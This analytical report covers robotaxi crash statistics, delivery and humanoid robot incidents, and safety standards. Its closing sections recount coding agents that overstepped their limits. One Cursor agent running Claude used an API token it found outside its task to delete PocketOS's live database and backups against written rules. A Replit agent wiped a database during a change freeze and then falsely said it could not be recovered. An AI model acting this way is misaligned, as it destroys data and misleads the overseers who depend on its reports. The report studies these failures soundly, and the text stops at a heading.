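Three is a small number, and luck could have made it smaller or larger. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet's true average over this distance were λ serious crashes, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be:

P(3 or fewer) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

When λ is 8.8, this comes to about 2.5%. At the other end, an average of 0.6 would produce three or more crashes about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval around three crashes therefore runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8, which gives these limits for the reduction:

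1 − 8.8 ÷ 58 = 85%

1 − 0.6 ÷ 58 = 99%

This assumes that the benchmark of 58 serious crashes is exactly right, which it can't be. But even if human drivers would have had only half as many, 29, the reduction would still be 90%, with an interval of about 70% to 98%. The interval would include zero reduction only if Waymo had overestimated the human rate more than sixfold.

Missing police reports are another source of error. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if it is classified as serious in the police report, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would rise to eight and the reduction would fall to 86%. The most recent crashes are presumably the most likely to lack a report, which is a reason for some caution about the latest quarter, when the expected number rose from 50 to 58 and Waymo's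 count stayed at three.

### NHTSA's crash reports

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes that happened while their automation was on or within 30 seconds of its use. It also covers Level 2 cars, for which the NTSB has found the data incomplete. At first, companies had to report driverless-car crashes that caused even trivial damage, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

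Since 16 June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash without injuries that causes $1,000 of damage or less if another car struck the automated one. They must still report it if only one vehicle was involved or if the automated car struck something. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) points out that no human crash data follow such an asymmetric rule, and it has stopped comparing minor-damage crashes with a human benchmark. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, so the change should not affect the figures in the table above.

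The revised form also collects less detail. It merged separate airbag entries for the two vehicles into one, dropped a question about police investigations, and removed addresses and postcodes. NHTSA restored the postcodes that September.

Redactions also remove details from crash reports. A federal report from Miami Beach, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a car that hit a cyclist during a U-turn and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The street names and exact date are blanked out. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly every crash narrative they read, and some companies had blanked out the whole text.

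Companies write these narratives themselves and sometimes omit important details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the narratives and checked the results against the rest of the form. In at least 18% of the crashes in which an airbag fired, the narrative didn't mention it. Because of the narratives' wording, the model also identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

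### An independent check

Outside checks matter because Waymo's own employees count the miles, write the crash reports and compare the robotaxis with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS, an insurer-funded institute, removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total. They read each report and kept a crash only if at least two of the three authors agreed that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, even counting the doubtful cases.

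Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's rate for all crashes varied by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

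Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the IIHS figure. That comparison is biased against Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo's cars but only police-reported injuries for human drivers.

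Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash narratives. Overstated mileage could explain the difference in crash rates only if Waymo had reported about three times its true mileage. Cruise's false report shows that a company can misdescribe a crash, but hiding hundreds of injury crashes would be far harder.

### Deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The estimate is rough because the human rate is an average across four urban areas in earlier years and doesn't reflect where Waymo's cars drive.

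Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes should be between zero and three, leaving aside cases marked unknown, and is probably at least one. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, an unofficial list. The crash should count under Waymo's rules even though the Waymo was waiting at a red light.

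| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | 95% interval | Compared with 6 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | At least 38% fewer |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 7% to almost 100% fewer |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 96% fewer to 20% more |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 90% fewer to 46% more |

The same three crashes are strong evidence of a lower crash rate when 58 were expected, but weak evidence when only six were. One fatal crash would be just few enough to rule out that the fleet is as deadly as human drivers, but two or three would be too many. If robotaxis halve deaths, Waymo would need about 730 million miles to show it, with perhaps eight fatal crashes where 16 were expected. At its recent pace of four million miles a week, it would not reach that total for more than two years.

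Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. But simulations of crashes that people caused cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that robotaxis might cause, such as the one in which a Cruise car kept driving with a pedestrian underneath it.

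### Empty cars and average drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS's police-reportable crashes were empty. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, Jang found that 28% injured someone, compared with 44% of the crashes in which the robotaxi had people in it. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes increased in the same proportion, there would be about 285, and the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 72% instead of 82%.

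That adjustment is crude, since the sample was small and included Cruise's cars. The airbag figures are better evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the difference, because airbags fire whether or not the robotaxi has passengers, and crashes that set them off are also down by 82%.

Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis increase traffic. Injury crashes are 82% less frequent with robotaxis, though, so robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

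The average human driver may be too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But even if removing the bad driving prevented half of all serious crashes, the benchmark would fall to 29, and Waymo's cars would still have 90% fewer serious crashes. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since it reflects how people drive. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend should expect a smaller benefit.

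Insurance claims help with two of these problems. Liability insurers generally pay when their own customer is at fault, so claims give some indication of blame, and insurers know the age of the cars. Waymo summarises a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), which compared claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent for Waymo and injury claims 92% less frequent. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of the advantage. However, the study is not independent of Waymo, and injury claims can arrive long after a crash.

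### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction near her school in Santa Monica. She hurried into the road between that car and the one ahead, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, according to the NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

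After one of its robotaxis hit a child outside an elementary school, Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

The second speed comes from a model of a human driver. In a comparison like this, the simulation starts with the car and the child where they actually were. The simulated driver sees the child appear, takes some time to react, and brakes, and the simulation calculates the car's speed when it reaches her. Waymo's simulated driver is sober and already looking towards the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver in the company's crash statistics.

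The result is very sensitive to the driver's reaction time. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, a car covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, Waymo's whole advantage comes from braking about 0.3 seconds before the simulated driver does.

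The comparison also appears to give the human driver the robotaxi's speed. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared. If the simulated driver takes one second to react, an impact at 14 mph means that she came into view 8.9 metres ahead:

7.6 + 1.3 = 8.9 metres

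The same driver approaching at 12 mph would cover 5.4 metres while reacting and 2.1 metres while braking, and would stop well short of her:

5.4 + 2.1 = 7.5 metres

The reaction time and braking rate here are illustrative, not Waymo's. Many real drivers would have been going faster. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. Waymo may well be right that its car reacted faster than a person could, but 17 mph may still have been too fast for the street. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

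### What the averages leave out

The overall reduction could hide a higher risk to a particular group, so Waymo also divides its injury crashes by type.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

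These figures are reassuring about people outside cars, though the IIHS's estimate for cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate. That estimate was based on three crashes, and its interval ranged from 62% lower to 269% higher. Neither source separates children from adults, so the pedestrian figure doesn't indicate how the cars behave around schools.

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas human drivers did both equally often. Robotaxis could be provoking some of these collisions by braking abruptly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or fired an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and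 Waymo's own errors were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, so the evidence doesn't suggest that abrupt braking has made these collisions more common overall.

The figures exclude harms that don't involve a collision. Illegally passing a school bus is not counted unless the car hits someone. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Such delays could lead to deaths, but they rarely appear in the federal data.

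The results also apply only to the places and software studied. They exclude motorways and Waymo's newer cities, cover cities with little snow, and combine many software versions, any of which could introduce a new defect. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison doesn't include Dallas or extend to that date.

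### Other companies' robotaxis

The evidence on Waymo doesn't show that other companies' robotaxis are safe. Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate without knowing the miles driven, and other companies publish little or no mileage data. The IIHS found that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough to tell the police about, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but these percentages don't show which company crashed more often per mile.

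Without mileage data, Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. This doesn't show that driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix. Most of the driverless crashes in the sample were Waymo's.

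Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage from every company, broken down by month, place and whether a human was supervising, and to stop companies from blanking out entire narratives. They read hundreds of reports by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

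## Delivery robots and humanoid robots among the public

Robotaxis keep to the road, but delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry food and groceries, drive along pavements. Several companies are also building humanoid robots for general work. Neither delivery robots nor humanoids can be fenced off from people in a public place.

The delivery robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and travel at up to 5 mph, according to NJDOT BPRC, a New Jersey resource centre for walking and cycling. A robot of that size can knock a person over, but it hits with far less energy than a car. Much of the danger comes from where it stops and what people have to do to avoid it.

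### Blocked ramps and sudden stops

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh in a power wheelchair. A Starship Technologies robot stood still on the kerb ramp at the far side, the slope from the road to the pavement. It did not move as the walk signal ran out, and the traffic light turned green while Ackerman was still in the street. She managed to squeeze onto the pavement, according to her account on the website of NCDJ, a centre for journalism about disability.

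The robot was stationary and nobody was hurt. The danger came from traffic, because a wheelchair user needs the ramp to get out of the road, while someone on foot can step onto the kerb at any point. Suppose a wheelchair user starts crossing a 12-metre road at 1.2 metres per second with 13 seconds left on the signal. They reach the other side in ten seconds, with three to spare. If the robot then takes ten seconds to clear the ramp, they are still in the road for seven seconds after the signal changes. The wait can be much longer. In Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks*, Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described being stuck behind a Starship robot for three light cycles.

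The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of the robots after Ackerman's complaint, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). It resumed them after Starship changed the software, and the service was running by January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

A robot can also cause a collision by stopping. On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, California, a robot run by Serve Robotics repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. As Chaney sped up to get round it, the robot braked and he ran into it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since.

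Online commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision. Serve's explanation, reported in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), counts against this accusation. The company said that software meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a person close by and stopped completely, which Serve called its "fail-safe state".

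Stopping is a safe state only if the people nearby have room to stop too. At 2 metres per second (4.5 mph), a scooter rider who takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 3 metres:

2 × 1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 3 metres

If the robot stops suddenly 2 metres ahead, the rider hits it before the scooter starts to slow. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a low speed limit alone doesn't prevent collisions. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan created the same hazard on a larger scale when they stopped in live traffic.

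Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, and the company said it would improve how its robots navigate. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco Robotics, which runs about 1,000 delivery robots in the United States and Europe, has started sending data on pavement obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The data could help the app's users get round fallen scooters and roadworks, but it doesn't help a wheelchair user who needs a robot to move off a ramp. A rule that robots must never wait on ramps would be more useful to people like Ackerman.

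### A campus, a bus and two bus shelters

The best-documented injury to a pedestrian happened at Arizona State University on 22 September 2023. Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, let a Starship robot cross in front of her and then tried to walk behind it. It reversed and knocked her down. According to the police report, the robot drove a short distance away, then reversed again and hit her as she lay on the ground. Police said video confirmed her description, and she reported back pain and a four-inch cut on her arm, according to a news story in AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee* (2024). 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reported that a Starship employee wanted her details so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

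Perez has since sued Starship. Her complaint goes further than the police report, alleging permanent injuries and defective software and sensors. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that Arizona law requires a human agent to monitor each robot and be able to take control. The complaint therefore also names an unidentified remote operator, who she alleges either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. Preventing another injury depends on whether the software or the operator was at fault, because new software would not fix an operator's mistake.

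At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. A bus driver braked hard, and standing passengers fell. The bus also hit the robot. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before police arrived. Starship disputes this, saying its data showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Both accounts could be partly true, since the robot might have waited several minutes and still left before police arrived.

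Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It rerouted its robots while it investigated. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, quotes Starship's head of operations as saying "exceptional situations do occur". But darkness at 6 p.m. in late October is normal in Estonia, and so are lit advertisements in a capital city. If Starship's explanation is right, the lighting was a triggering condition of the kind that carmakers following ISO 21448 are meant to look for in advance.

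In Chicago, a Serve delivery robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter on 22 March 2026, and a Coco robot shattered another shelter two days later. Two such crashes so close together, by different companies' robots, suggest a shared weakness in detecting glass more than one company's bad luck. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* explains that glass is harder to detect when it is clean. Vijay Kumar, who heads the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, likened the robots to self-driving cars that run into "edge cases", situations that developers have not yet modelled.

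### Thirty thousand miles is not very far

Chicago is unusual in having both incident reports and a figure for distance travelled. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* says that Coco and Serve reported "just a handful" of safety incidents in 2025, when their robots travelled nearly 30,000 miles on the city's pavements. If a handful means five, that is about one incident every 6,000 miles.

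That rate is hard to use. Some of the incidents were things people did to robots, such as flipping three of them over. The distance is also tiny by the standards of automated vehicles. Waymo's fleet drives 30,000 miles in about an hour and a quarter. Even if the Chicago robots had caused no serious injuries at all in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be:

3 ÷ 30,000 = one serious injury every 10,000 miles

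Coco also says its robots had traveled more than a million miles making deliveries before one hit a structure like the bus shelter. That figure is a better measure of how rare such collisions are, but it comes from the company and doesn't cover injuries.

Residents counted very differently. A petition to pause the robots had collected more than 350 incident reports and 2,350 signatures by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The petition's reports came from people who sought out a campaign against the robots, so they probably include many annoyances and some exaggeration. The companies' reports are likely to miss some injuries. Their permits require them to report injuries, according to CBS News, but they can report only those they know about. One man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and said he needed stitches.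 Serve said that he had "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

The petition asked the city to publish its findings on safety and disability access before letting the robots continue. Chicago has continued the programme, which will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. After the shelter collisions, Mayor Brandon Johnson said the trial was "serving its purpose" by showing what works. A trial can show what works only if the city measures the right things, and a count of injuries would not include Ackerman's near miss or Grishman's three light cycles.

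### Why a humanoid has no simple off switch

A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, while a delivery robot stays upright where it is. The humanoid balances by constantly measuring its lean and adjusting its joints, which it can't do without power. An ordinary emergency stop, which makes a robot arm safer, can therefore make a humanoid fall onto someone nearby.

A rough estimate of the energy treats the robot as a stiff, uniform rod that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass starts at half its height and ends at the floor, so the energy of the fall is:

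E = m × g × L ÷ 2

Here m is the robot's mass, L is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot that weighs 70 kilograms and stands 1.7 metres tall:

70 × 9.8 × 0.85 = about 583 joules

| Machine (illustrative) | Mass | Motion | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 25 kg | Rolling at 5 mph | 62 joules |
| Small humanoid, 1.3 m tall | 35 kg | Toppling to the floor | 223 joules |
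| Adult-sized humanoid, 1.7 m tall | 70 kg | Toppling to the floor | 583 joules |

The top of the rod moves fastest and hits the floor at √(3gL), which for the larger robot is 7.1 metres per second, or about 16 mph. The robot would hit a standing person earlier in the fall and less hard. Its head would hit a child 1.2 metres tall, standing 1.2 metres away, when the robot had tipped through 45 degrees and gained about 170 joules. Someone kneeling or lying on the floor could be hit with much more energy. From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time to notice it and get out of the way.

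A real robot has joints, and if they went limp it would probably crumple instead of toppling like a rod. That would lower the speed of its head but not the total energy. Limiting motor force protects people working beside a robot arm, but it doesn't help in a fall because the energy comes from gravity.

A designer could have the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, or keep the legs balancing while the arms stop. Either is a sensible response to most faults, but both need the robot's software and motors to work, and a person usually hits an emergency stop because something is not working. If the balance software has failed and the robot is thrashing about, somebody has to either let it thrash or cut the power and let it fall. Keeping people at least the robot's height away would protect them from a simple fall, but would rule out much of the work that humanoids are supposed to do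 alongside people.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

No existing ISO standard fully covers this hazard in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

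The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers robots that have "actively controlled stability" and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels. The draft is meant to deal with all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, so falling after a loss of power belongs in it. The published summary doesn't specify what manufacturers would have to do about that hazard, such as whether a robot must sit down before it shuts off.

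The scope leaves two large gaps in protection for the public. It is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop, at a festival or in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely, including by remote control, although these would land just as hard if they fell.

ISO listed the document in mid-2026 as a committee draft, an early stage at which the responsible committee reviews the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the working group. On that timetable, the standard would appear around the middle of 2028. A separate second part is planned on integrating these robots into a work site.

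Europe plans to adopt the text too. Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists its version, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), under the EU's Machinery Regulation. But the regulation applies from January 2027, so for about 18 months manufacturers may have to show that their balancing robots are safe without a finished standard to follow.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, an American company, is developing humanoid robots for general use at work and in the home. On 21 November 2025, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo,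 *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). His lawyers say Figure fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (OODA Loop, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*).

Figure denies wrongdoing and says it fired Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*.

The skull warning that made headlines describes a possible injury, rather than one that happened. Based on the figures above, an adult-sized humanoid could plausibly fracture a skull just by falling on someone, so the warning is not very surprising. The more serious allegation is that Figure knew of the hazard and turned down ways to reduce it. A ruling on why Gruendel lost his job might not settle that allegation, because a company can have good grounds for firing a safety engineer who is right about the robots.

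### Robots that take instructions from language models

A humanoid meant for general work must turn spoken requests into movements, and researchers have proposed using language models for this. In one method, called SayCan, a programmer gives the robot a list of actions such as "find an apple" and "go to the table", and the language model estimates how likely each action is to help with the request. If its estimates reflect a distorted picture of the people involved, the robot may act on it.

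Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several highly rated language models for these risks. They first gave the models robot tasks involving people, including how close to come to someone, what facial expression to show, and how to act in a rescue or help at home. They varied characteristics such as race, gender, nationality and disability in the descriptions of the people, and the models' answers changed with them. For example, models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

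In a second set of tests, the researchers checked whether the models would accept harmful instructions written in ordinary language. Every model failed, and between them they approved harmful instructions including ones to take away people's mobility aids, ones involving sexual predation, and ones containing misstatements that could cause an accident.

Every model failed, but the researchers deliberately used a strict standard, under which a system that fails a safety test is unfit for use until somebody finds and fixes the cause. The result may therefore be less bad than it sounds, and it does not estimate how often a robot would hurt someone. The tests measured what models wrote in reply to prompts, not what a robot then did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones might refuse more of these instructions or fail on different ones.

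A robot's other safeguards would stop some bad instructions, but probably not all. A force limit might keep a robot from crushing a hand, but it would not prevent the robot from taking someone's walking stick, which requires hardly any force and could leave the owner stranded. To prevent that, the robot has to recognise what the stick is for and who needs it.

Bias can enter through the software that robots use to detect people, before the language model does anything. Azeem and colleagues cite studies in which such software was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin in images. These laboratory measurements don't show that a robot has injured anyone for this reason. But a robot that stops only when it detects a person gives less protection to the people it tends to miss, who could include children at a kerb or on a shop floor.

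Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe on a robot, developers should instead validate the robot within particular operating limits. For a home robot, those limits could be a fixed list of chores it may do and objects it may handle. Such a robot would be less impressive than one that does whatever its owner asks, but much easier to test.

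## The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database

An AI agent can do damage with one line of text. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by the US company Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

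### Nine seconds, then two days

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it hit a credential that didn't match. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, deleting the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

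Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime, PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest firms were missing entirely from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

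Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos, a figure that covers only the time until Crane wrote his post. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Getting the problem to someone who could solve it apparently took most of the two days.

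Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. At the time of writing, Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

### Five barriers

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor supplied more. The rule that the agent later quoted banned destructive git commands, which change the history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume over the internet isn't a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what happened. Better wording might have helped, but instructions rank low in the hierarchy of controls, whether a person or a model has to follow them.

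The token was far too powerful for its purpose. Crane says that nothing warned him it could delete volumes, and that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes the second point. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make these options obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains might have needed access to the production environment, where it could presumably still have deleted the database.

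Some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is a weak defence, because an agent that can read a file can use any password in it. But Crane could hardly have judged the danger of storing the token without knowing what the token could do.

PocketOS kept its test and production environments separate, but a token that covered the whole account worked in both. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent came to target the production volume.

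Nobody had to confirm the deletion. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent by a program took effect immediately. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used the same command on the wrong volume and lost a production database (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Railway's support staff told the customer that the deletion was permanent. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, so the hazard was probably not specific to agents.

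Backups, the last safeguard, were unavailable to PocketOS at first, but Railway later restored a copy. Crane says the deletion destroyed the backups on the volume, as Railway's documentation had warned. Abdelwahab says it made them "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for everyone. It isn't clear which copy Railway restored, or why its staff had told the earlier customer that nothing could be done. A daily copy kept at another company would have limited PocketOS's loss to a day's bookings.

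### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied, "I violated every principle I was given," and listed the rules it had broken. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane and many headlines presented the reply as the agent's testimony.

The reply is weak evidence of why the model deleted the database, because language models have little or no access to the computation that produced their earlier output. The model wrote the reply from the text in its context, which probably included the safety rules, the command and a question from an upset user. An apology that cites the rules is a likely continuation of that text, whatever caused the deletion. Another model given the same text could write a similar confession to something it never did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*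 adds that agents can produce text that appeases the user, and Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis.

Parts of the confession can still be checked. Railway confirms that the agent sent the command, and a log would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation first. The claim that it "guessed" is much harder to verify. Any reasoning the model wrote before sending the command would be better evidence than the confession, as would repeated runs of the same task with one condition changed.

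### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which writes and hosts software, deleted a production database while building an app for SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it anyway and told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

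| Barrier | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | A ban on changes, with 11 warnings in capitals | Rules against guessing and destructive git commands |
| Limited access | Agent could write to live data | Token covered the whole account |
| Separate test system | Test and live versions shared one database | Separate, but the token worked in both |
| Confirmation | None that stopped the deletion | None for requests from programs |
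| Backup | Worked, though the agent denied it existed | Worked, after two days of doubt |

The same four barriers failed in both cases, and both victims recovered their data from a backup they had been led to think was unavailable. Replit's ban on changes was much clearer than the rule about git commands, so vague wording can't fully explain the failures.

Replit's shared database does seem to have mattered. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline and had current models repeat the task. The models wiped the production data in about half of the runs. When the researchers changed only the database, so that the tests used a temporary one, the production data stayed intact in all 15 runs.

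### How often agents overstep

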